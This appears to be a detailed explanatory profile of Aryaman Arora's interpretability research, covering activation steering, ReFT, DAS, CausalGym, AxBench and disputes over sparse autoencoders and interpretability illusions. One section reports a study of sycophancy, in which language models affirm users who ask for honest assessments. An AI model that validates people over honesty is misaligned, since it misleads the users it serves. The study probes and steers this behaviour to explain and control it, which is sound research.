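# Aryaman Arora on what interpretability can achieve and how to test it

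## What Arora wants interpretability to do

Aryaman Arora is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. He works on interpretability, the research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it, and he studies language models. A language model acquires its abilities by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, so its developers never write down the procedures it uses. They can read every number the model computes and still not know what the numbers do. Interpretability researchers want to explain this, but they disagree about what counts as success. Some want a faithful description of the mechanism, while Arora mostly asks whether a method lets someone change what a model does, and whether a method that needs fewer resources would have worked as well.

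Arora studied computer science and linguistics at Georgetown University, where he worked with the linguist and computer scientist Nathan Schneider, and interned at ETH Zürich, Apple and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He moved to California in September 2023 to start his PhD under Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts. His web pages give inconsistent details about his current position. His homepage, whose last news item dates from May 2025, lists him as a second-year student. *Recruiting*, an undated call for student collaborators, lists him as a third-year student and a part-time researcher at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. A later version of the call doesn't mention Transluce. The latest dated record, *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, May 2026), gives Stanford as his only affiliation.

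Arora states his own opinions on his website and in social media posts. Nearly all the experiments are in joint papers, whose arguments belong to all their coauthors. He led CausalGym (2024), was joint first author of ReFT (2024), AxBench (2025) and PreFT (2026), and was sixth of ten authors on a 2026 study of sycophancy. Potts coauthored most of these papers. He also writes about the field under his own name, but those writings are not evidence of what Arora, his student, thinks.

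### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation or representation. An activation can contain thousands of numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that a point further along the direction expresses the concept more strongly.

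The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means, or DiffMean. Suppose activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) over texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 1) over other texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0), so the concept lies only along the first axis. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) rescale the direction to length one, here (1, 0), and use it for concept detection and steering. To detect whether a text contains the concept, they multiply a new activation by the direction entry by entry and add up the results. The activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the bridge average's score of 3 than to the other average's score of 1. To steer the model's output towards the concept, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding it three times turns (1, 4) into (4, 4).

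DiffMean picks up whatever separates the two sets of texts. If the bridge texts were mostly travel writing, part of the direction would represent travel writing.

A linear probe finds its direction by training instead of averaging. Training scores each activation against a trial direction, converts the score into a probability that the concept is present, and adjusts the direction until the probabilities fit the labels. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. Steering is one kind of intervention, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a test of causal effect and detection as a weaker test.

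Unlike DiffMean and probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples. Potts (2026) explains how one works in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a comic song about the field's quarrels. The SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from that list. Each entry has its own direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its entry's value. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one recognisable concept, and they usually have a language model label the directions. Potts sees two difficulties. The harder the training pushes entries towards zero, the less exact the reconstruction becomes. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which directions the model itself uses, because different sets of directions can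 rebuild the same activations.

### What he says the work is for

In *About*, Arora describes understanding learned systems as "both an obligation for scientists and a necessity for engineers". He writes that he came to this view by accepting the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods which learn from data at scale beat systems that people design by hand. After he gave up on designing better systems himself, the question that still interested him was how and why the learned ones work. He also hopes that this understanding will have practical applications.

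On his homepage, Arora says he is "excited about causal approaches and insights from linguistics" but "not committed to any particular line of work". CausalGym reflects his interest in causal approaches by comparing ways of finding the features that drive a model's grammatical choices.

By his third year, Arora's emphasis had moved towards putting interpretability to use. In both versions of the recruiting call, he looks for new applications of interpretability to "the entire LM training stack", with the aim of improving models by understanding them better. One of his project ideas is to use interpretability methods when filtering pretraining data. Another is to compare two models by what happens inside them, or two datasets by their effects on what happens inside a model. He also wants to train agents to do interpretability research, and remarks in passing that SAE features seem the wrong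 tool to give them.

In the later version of the call, Arora proposes benchmarks for activation oracles, which are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. He worries that they inherit the alignment problems of ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The benchmarks would compare the oracles with simply prompting the model or asking it to confess. He says he expects the oracles to do poorly, though there are no results yet to support this. It is typical of him to look for a simpler alternative first and then test whether the elaborate method beats it.

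In December 2024 Arora seems to have thought that all this requires very little understanding. *ai preds*, an anonymous collection of notes, reproduces a post under his name arguing that useful explanations of language models may need no further progress on understanding them. Researchers could use computing power to search for explanations and score each one by how well it lets them reconstruct the model's activations. The best-scoring explanation would not have to recover "the truth" as long as it explained the model's behaviour. Arora has consistently wanted explanations that someone can score, but this position is hard to reconcile with an obligation on scientists to understand. Perhaps he changed his mind, since *About* is the later text, or perhaps by "understanding" he means little more than an explanation that predicts well.

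Arora writes in *Recruiting* that he strongly agrees with the computer scientist Omar Khattab that projects, not papers, are the unit of impact in AI research. He reasons that good software makes experiments easy to run, which leaves more time for ideas, and that other people adopt it. He maintains five libraries and says they have hundreds of users. The main one is pyvene, which the other four depend on. The paper *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), with Arora as third author, describes it as a tool for intervening on the internal states of models written in PyTorch, the standard deep-learning framework. The interventions can be fixed or include trainable parts, and users can share the altered models. The library pyreft finetunes models by editing activations, axbench and causalgym contain the benchmarks of the same names, and tinylang compares model architectures on toy tasks.

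### ReFT: an interpretability tool turned into a training method

Representation finetuning, or ReFT, is the clearest early example of what Arora means by usefulness. Finetuning adapts a trained model to a new task. LoRA, the common way to do this with little compute, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them. In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) instead trained small edits to the model's activations, using a form of edit taken from a method for testing hypotheses about models.

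That method is distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a swap: run the model on one input, record an activation, and insert it while the model processes a different input. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the activation carries the concept in question. DAS swaps only the part of the activation that lies along a few directions, and it learns which directions make the prediction come out best. With h for the current activation, s for the one recorded from the other input, and R for a matrix whose rows are the chosen directions, the swap is

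h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh).

Here Rh is the current activation's position along the chosen directions, and Rs is the recorded activation's position. Rᵀ turns the difference between them into a change to the full activation. Everything outside the chosen directions stays the same.

LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, drops the second input. In place of Rs it puts a target that it computes from the current activation:

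h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Training adjusts R, W and b to make the model more likely to produce the desired text, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In the two-dimensional example, suppose R picks out the first axis and the target on that axis is 4. LoReFT then moves the activation (1, 4) by 3, to (4, 4), but moves (3, 4) by only 1. Steering with a fixed vector would move both by the same amount. LoReFT makes these edits at selected layers, on a set number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

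LoReFT trained between 15 and 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The scores depended on the task.

| Task | Base model | LoReFT | LoRA | Parameters trained, as % of model (LoReFT / LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, mean accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 0.031 / 0.826 |
| Commonsense reasoning, mean accuracy | Llama 3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 0.026 / 0.700 |
| Arithmetic, mean accuracy | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | 0.031 / 0.826 |
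| Arithmetic, mean accuracy | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 0.025 / 0.670 |
| Instruction following, win rate | Llama 2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | 0.0039 / 0.1245 |
| Language understanding (GLUE), mean score | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | 0.014 / 0.225 |

The LoRA figures come from earlier papers, so the methods were not run side by side under one set-up. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT than LoRA did, scoring 85.2 on commonsense reasoning with Llama 3 8B. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic. *ReFT* attributes this to the chain of reasoning the model has to write out, because an edit to the prompt affects the output less as the output gets longer. LoReFT can also take more computation to run than LoRA despite having fewer parameters, because it adds a small fixed overhead to each request, while LoRA's additions can be merged into the weights and then add none.

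The ReFT paper says that interpretability research "often struggles to contribute directly to improving models" and offers ReFT as one way to overcome this. That is fair if it means that the idea for ReFT came from interpretability research. It is weaker evidence that understanding a model helps to improve it, because nobody had to know what the learned directions meant. The paper also leaves open why the edits work, suggesting that they may create new causal pathways in the model or strengthen old ones.

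### Two papers from 2026

One of Arora's project ideas in *Recruiting* was to use ReFT to repeat a set of LoRA experiments by the company Thinking Machines. PreFT does this, but it is mainly about efficiently serving many users who each have their own finetuned version of the same model. A model first reads the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chip can calculate. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. If every user has a separate adapter (a set of trained additions or edits to the model), the chip has to fetch all the adapters again for each new token. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues therefore apply the adapter only to the prompt and switch it off before the answer begins. The adapter still influences the answer because the model uses what it computed for the prompt when generating each token.

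With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, prompt-only ReFT produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA serving, and prompt-only LoRA produced 1.87 times as many. The prompt-only adapters probably reduced quality slightly. After supervised training, which uses example answers, the difference on later tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). This doesn't rule out a real difference, and on the 8-billion-parameter model the ordinary adapters scored higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. After reinforcement learning, where the model learns from whether its answers are correct, the prompt-only adapters scored about two points lower on average, a significant difference.

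The team also tested the old explanation for ReFT's trouble with arithmetic, that the prompt's influence fades over long outputs. Prompt-only LoRA kept to requested lengths as well as ordinary LoRA did, but prompt-only ReFT far exceeded them, often continuing until it hit the 32,000-token limit.

PreFT doesn't require knowing what an adapter does to a model's activations. ReFT contributed the idea of editing only some tokens, and the speedup comes from matching the work to the hardware. Prompt-only LoRA, which uses nothing else from interpretability, gets almost the same speedup on the largest model and does better on long texts.

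The other paper, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), does look inside the model. It studies the tendency of language models to affirm users who ask for an honest assessment. The researchers suspected that models misjudge what users want, so they first prompted models to describe the user's likely state of mind and score it from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user is seeking validation or emotional support. On questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' open-ended descriptions.

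They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. The scores often came from a different model, so a probe might learn the direction in Llama's activations that best predicts Gemini's scores for the user. Adding or subtracting the direction while Llama generated its answer changed the answer. Steering towards assumptions such as validation-seeking made responses more validating, while steering towards the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less validating. One dimension had the opposite of the expected effect, as steering towards the assumption that the user sought objectivity made answers more evasive. The effects were weak on factual questions and on questions containing false beliefs about cancer.

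Part of this work required only prompting, which revealed the assumptions without access to the model's internals. A survey suggested a possible reason for them. For a set of questions that implicitly seek validation, 94% of responses expected emotional support or reassurance when the question was put to another person, compared with 58% when it was put to an AI system. A model that has learned from conversations between people may carry over what people expect from each other.

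The fine control did depend on activations. Probes trained directly on sycophancy also reduced it, but at worst they cut a standard measure of answer quality by more than half, while the assumption probes lowered that measure by about a tenth at most. Cheng and colleagues base their case against prompting as a remedy on earlier work that found it too blunt. They acknowledge that their directions may capture correlated features of language rather than an assumption about the user.

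## Testing whether an internal feature causes behaviour

A linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the first is high whenever the subject of the sentence is plural. A probe will learn this pattern and may label every sentence correctly. But if the later layers use only the second entry, the model will produce the same verb regardless of the first entry's value.

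Swapping activations between two matched sentences tests whether a model uses a concept such as grammatical number. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". If replacing an activation in the first sentence with the corresponding one from the second makes the model prefer "are", its choice of verb depends on something in that activation.

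A swap can also test a hypothesis about an intermediate step. In the lecture slides *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger uses a model that adds two-digit numbers. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If some part of the activation stores the carry, moving that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Neither sum equals 32, so the model can't have got that answer by copying the other result.

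### The DAS edit

Replacing a whole activation moves everything the other sentence put there, whereas DAS moves only the part along its chosen directions. With b for the activation being edited, s for the one from the other sentence and R for the directions, the edit is

new b = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

If b = (1, 4), s = (3, 0) and R = (1, 0), then Rb is 1 and Rs is 3. Rᵀ turns the difference of 2 into (2, 0), and adding that to b gives (3, 4). The first entry now comes from the other sentence, and the second is unchanged.

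Training starts from a random R and keeps the model's weights frozen. The training program makes the swap on many pairs of sentences, and after each batch it adjusts R to make the predicted word, here "are", more probable. DAS thus uses the model's output to choose its direction, whereas probes and DiffMean use only activations and labels. Using the output makes DAS powerful but also leads people to distrust it.

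### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with other ways of finding a direction. It used 29 tasks about English grammar, 28 of them from SyntaxGym, a collection of sentences for testing what models know about syntax. One task uses the author/authors pair, and others involve reflexives ("himself" or "themselves") and sentences that mislead the reader at first. The nine models tested, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, came from Pythia, an open family of models trained on the same data in the same order.

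Seven methods each supplied one direction: four that use labels (DAS, a linear probe, DiffMean and linear discriminant analysis) and three that don't (principal component analysis, k-means clustering and a random vector). Each direction was tested with the same swap, so differences in score come from the directions.

A log odds-ratio measures the effect of the swap. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and the reverse after it. The odds were 8 to 1 for "is" and are now 8 to 1 for "are", a 64-fold change whose natural logarithm is about 4.2. A swap that changes nothing scores 0. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged these scores over layers and tasks.

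| Pythia model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: DiffMean | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every model size. On the largest model, principal component analysis and k-means scored a little under 2. Linear discriminant analysis scored 0.27, even though it uses labels, and a random vector scored 0.01.

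The selectivity columns correct for a known weakness. Earlier work had shown that a variant of DAS produces sizeable effects even in a model with random weights, which has no mechanism to find. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the control task, an idea from research on probes. They kept the sentences and their grouping but replaced the expected words with arbitrary ones, so that where the gender task expects "he" or "she", the control expects "dog" or "give". A method that succeeds at this is showing its own flexibility. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. (It can exceed the raw effect because a swap sometimes pushes the arbitrary words the wrong way.)

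DAS loses most of its lead. At 70 million parameters it beats the probe by only 0.01. The probe beats DAS from 160 million parameters upwards, and DiffMean does too from 1.4 billion. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. Low selectivity shows that DAS could have found a direction for almost any pair of words, which makes its success on "is" and "are" less informative, but it doesn't prove that a particular DAS direction is spurious.

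The smallest model's results give a more direct reason for suspicion. On a task that requires choosing between "ever" and "never", it is right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Swapping the entire activation scored 0.10, as did the probe, while DAS scored 5.50 with a single direction. Since moving a small part of the activation from the other sentence had a large effect and moving all of it had almost none, the DAS edit probably created a combination that neither sentence produces. The control task cut the DAS score to 1.13.

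Arora and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for this work in August 2024 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. They acknowledge that it covers only English, one model family and single directions. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark, has four tasks and five models, and one of its tracks compares DAS with sparse autoencoders.

### How two grammatical mechanisms formed in training

Arora and colleagues also used the swaps to follow Pythia-1B through training. One task concerns the word "any", which needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" takes "some". In the finished model, information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. The model uses it there to choose the next word.

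This route formed in stages. At training step 1,000, the information went more or less straight to the end of the sentence. The word "has" had become important by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. The second task tests whether the model leaves a gap where a question word belongs, as in "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of". The mechanism for this task appeared at step 2,000, and the main verb became part of it after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues concluded that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages, not gradually.

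This 2024 result covers two tasks in one model. A fast but gradual change between two saved checkpoints would look like a jump. DAS also found effects before any training, although it and the probe largely identified the same positions as most important.

The closest later evidence is in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tested a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a different task at several points in its training. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". Ordinary linear DAS improved roughly in step with the model, which began to learn the task around step 3,000. A much more flexible version succeeded almost perfectly throughout, even before training. The experiment didn't trace how information moves through the sentence, so it neither confirms nor refutes the stages.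 But it means that a history of training obtained with DAS depends on how flexible the search is.

### Can DAS create the structure it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

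Suppose the input is 1, and we swap in the value from input 5 along a direction that mixes the first two entries equally. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if it had received 5, although the swap didn't change the third entry, which normally carries the number to the output. Instead, the swap took the difference between the inputs in the first entry, which has no effect on the output, and added half of that difference to the second entry, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They reported one case in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 to which earlier work had assigned almost no role in the name task, and others in the recall of facts.

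*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which lists Arora fourth of seven authors, rejects the word "illusion" and treats these effects as facts about the geometry of representations. It argues, among other things, that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. The test drops the part of a direction that later weights map to zero and checks whether the effect shrinks. In the toy network, the third entry plainly carries the number, yet swapping along its shortened direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Makelov's code rescales the shortened direction to length one, which restores the full 5 in the toy network. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but say it would make the problem worse.

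Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. At most 4.2% of swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward layers changed the answer as predicted, compared with 70% for a direction in the model's main stream of activations. Makelov and colleagues had relied on shifts in probability, which can be large even when the answer never changes. In the experiment on facts, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS learns its parameters from examples, so Wu and colleagues insist on using many for training and separate ones for testing.

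These points limit what the GPT-2 cases prove, but the toy network still shows that the problem is possible. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the main stream for the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments, so they didn't reject the method. Potts, a coauthor of the reply, wrote in 2026 that the disputed structure is mathematically real, but granted that a pathway no input can activate may be irrelevant.

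*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which Potts also coauthored, shows that edited activations commonly depart from natural ones. For example, suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. In experiments with DAS, edits along an average difference, and sparse autoencoders, the edited activations differed measurably from natural ones.

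Such a departure is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if it activates units that are inactive for natural inputs. In a small worked example by Grant and colleagues, an edit changes the network's decision as intended in two cases, but in one of them it does so only through a unit that never fires for real members of the target class. An edit that looks harmless in one context can also change the output in another, and nobody can test every context.

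Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a training term that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, the term also made directions transfer better to new classes. But it reduces all differences from natural activations alike, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which differences matter.

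### Random models and new cases

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general problem. DAS assumes that a concept lies along straight directions, but the theory behind it doesn't require this. They replaced R with a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space before the swap and unbend it afterwards. They proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, so a perfect match would not show how the network works. The main conditions for the proof are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output.

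In practice the flexible maps exceeded what the theorem guarantees, reaching 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This doesn't directly undermine CausalGym, which allows only single straight directions. But Sutter and colleagues have no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow, and some concepts may not lie along straight directions.

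Potts answers that a finding must generalise to new cases, and he says that structure found in random networks doesn't do so in any meaningful way. One of Sutter's experiments supports him, since the maps failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the training data. But the maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so it matters how new the cases are. CausalGym's test sentences don't overlap with its training sentences, but they come from the same templates, so they test the easier kind of generalisation.

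Potts concedes that training on every relevant example would give the strongest guarantee that a direction is right, but would leave no hard cases for testing whether the structure is real or spurious. He also accepts that the theorem raises a problem that harder tests can't fully solve.

SAEs need the same comparison with random models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe what each feature responds to, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activate the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were often similar too.

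The gap was wider in smaller models. Features in the later layers of trained models also responded to a broader range of tokens than features in random models, which tended to respond to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and also measuring how abstract the features are.

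## Comparing steering methods with prompting and finetuning

A swap between matched sentences can show that a direction affects what a model writes, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the direction, because someone who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues therefore compared steering methods from interpretability research with prompting and finetuning on the same concepts.

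The concepts came from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models. The SAE features already had short labels, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. Using these labels as concepts should have helped the SAEs, because every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

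Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other 72 as it normally would. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost under a cent. Potts estimates in *Methodological disaster zone* that the computing to train GemmaScope cost more than $200,000. But that sum covered SAEs at many layers, and training them didn't require anyone to name the concepts in advance.

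### How AxBench scores a method

In the detection test, each method scores new texts for the presence of a concept. Some texts lack the concept but use a related word in another sense, such as a text about savings banks when the concept is river banks. A method's result is the probability that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

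In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relating to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

The harmonic mean of subscores 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any subscore makes the overall score 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the instruction therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Wu and colleagues chose this strict scoring because they found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction.

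For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the strength that did best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and they put this prompt before the user's instruction.

*AxBench* also introduced ReFT-r1, a method that trains a single direction for both tests. It scores every token's activation against the direction and sets negative scores to zero. It then multiplies the direction by the average of the few highest scores and adds the result to all the activations. Training adjusts the direction to make the answers containing the concept more probable, and penalises scores outside the highest few.

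| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | – |

These are averages over the four settings. Prompting leads in steering because of its results on the larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.7, but on the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting reached 1.07 while LoReFT scored below 0.78. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only at layer 10 of the small model.

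Wu and colleagues also compared each method with SAEs concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. The win rates against SAEs were 94.5% for prompting, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 58.7% for DiffMean. These figures are from the paper's results table, but its text gives higher ones for ReFT-r1 and DiffMean. DiffMean's advantage over SAEs is fairly modest, and both are far behind prompting.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and uses nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. Using Gemma's activations improved the score by only about 0.03.

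The linear probe detected concepts as well as DiffMean did but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for getting the model to produce it.

The same gap appears within the SAE results. For each concept, Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated the labelled training texts, instead of relying on the SAE's labels. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering slipped from 0.165 to 0.157. So for many concepts the SAE contained a better detector than the labelled feature. Poor labels can explain most of the SAEs' weakness in detection, but choosing features this way did not improve steering. The SAEs may still contain other features that respond less reliably to a concept but have more effect on the output.

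Wu and colleagues still attribute the SAEs' low scores partly to the labels. Automatic labelling favours features tied to particular words and tends to miss abstract ones, but they leave open whether better labels would raise the scores. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction training because no others were available.

### Choosing better SAE features

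Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers have been steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. One feature in an early layer responded to "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in a late layer didn't respond to the word "hair", but at the right strength it made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

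To find output features, they first apply the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores to a feature's direction, and take the 20 words with the highest scores. They then amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure the probability of the most likely of those 20 words. This takes one run of the model and no labelled examples.

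On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, dropping features with low output scores raised the SAE steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401 in the original *AxBench* results. Filtering multiplied the SAE score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The twofold to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the SAE scores in *AxBench* (0.191 and 0.140), which were much lower than their own unfiltered scores.

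Part of the remaining difference may come from the scoring. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged each subscore over the answers before taking the harmonic mean. If one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2, *AxBench* gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives subscores of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, though neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

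Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered average covers only concepts whose features passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500. In the broader sample of features that Arad and colleagues studied, even a cut-off ten times looser than their best one excluded about 60%. The output score helps predict which features will steer, but it doesn't help a user whose concept has no such feature.

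Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through the model and looked for SAE features active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs, and steered Gemma-2-9B towards those tags. On several of the site's forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They still scored below prompting, and the method didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

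The result does show that some SAE features have effects that match their labels. On the concept subscore alone, steering with the selected features nearly matched prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that the selection worked mostly because it matched features to tags.

But Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features and ask which labels suit them, whereas a user starts from a concept and needs a way to steer towards it. Keeping only the 50 best pairs biases the test in the SAE's favour. The new labels also seem to be easier, because prompting scored higher on them than on the old ones. LoRA might have too, but it was scored on the *AxBench* concepts, so the claimed parity compares results from two different lists. *AxBench* also drew its concepts from SAE labels, so it doesn't exactly match what a user would ask for, but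 Wu and colleagues fixed the list without checking which features steered well. A fairer comparison would fix the list first, run every method on all of it, and count a concept with no usable feature as a failure.

Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanations is mistaken. They say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, and they present choosing it separately for each feature as an improvement. But *AxBench* states that it chose the strength separately for each concept, and it also scaled the strength by how active each feature can get. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice is less noisy, though, because they based it on 15 answers per strength instead of five.

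Their complaint about the judge is better founded. When they amplified a feature labelled "training", the model filled its answer with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge scored the answer 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found that people rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

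Arora's public reaction was to ask on Twitter, "has anyone ever written a diss track of your paper". Potts replied with his song.

Feature selection is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends including those that the scores miss. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

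### Training better steering vectors

Arora and his coauthors tried to make steering work as well as prompting by changing how they train the steering vector, the direction added to the model's activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025), on which Arora is third author, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Standard training only makes answers that contain the concept more probable. RePS uses two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and trains the vector so that the model favours one over the other.

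Let C be the average log-probability per token of the answer with the concept, and O that of the ordinary answer. While the vector is active, training increases

βC − O.

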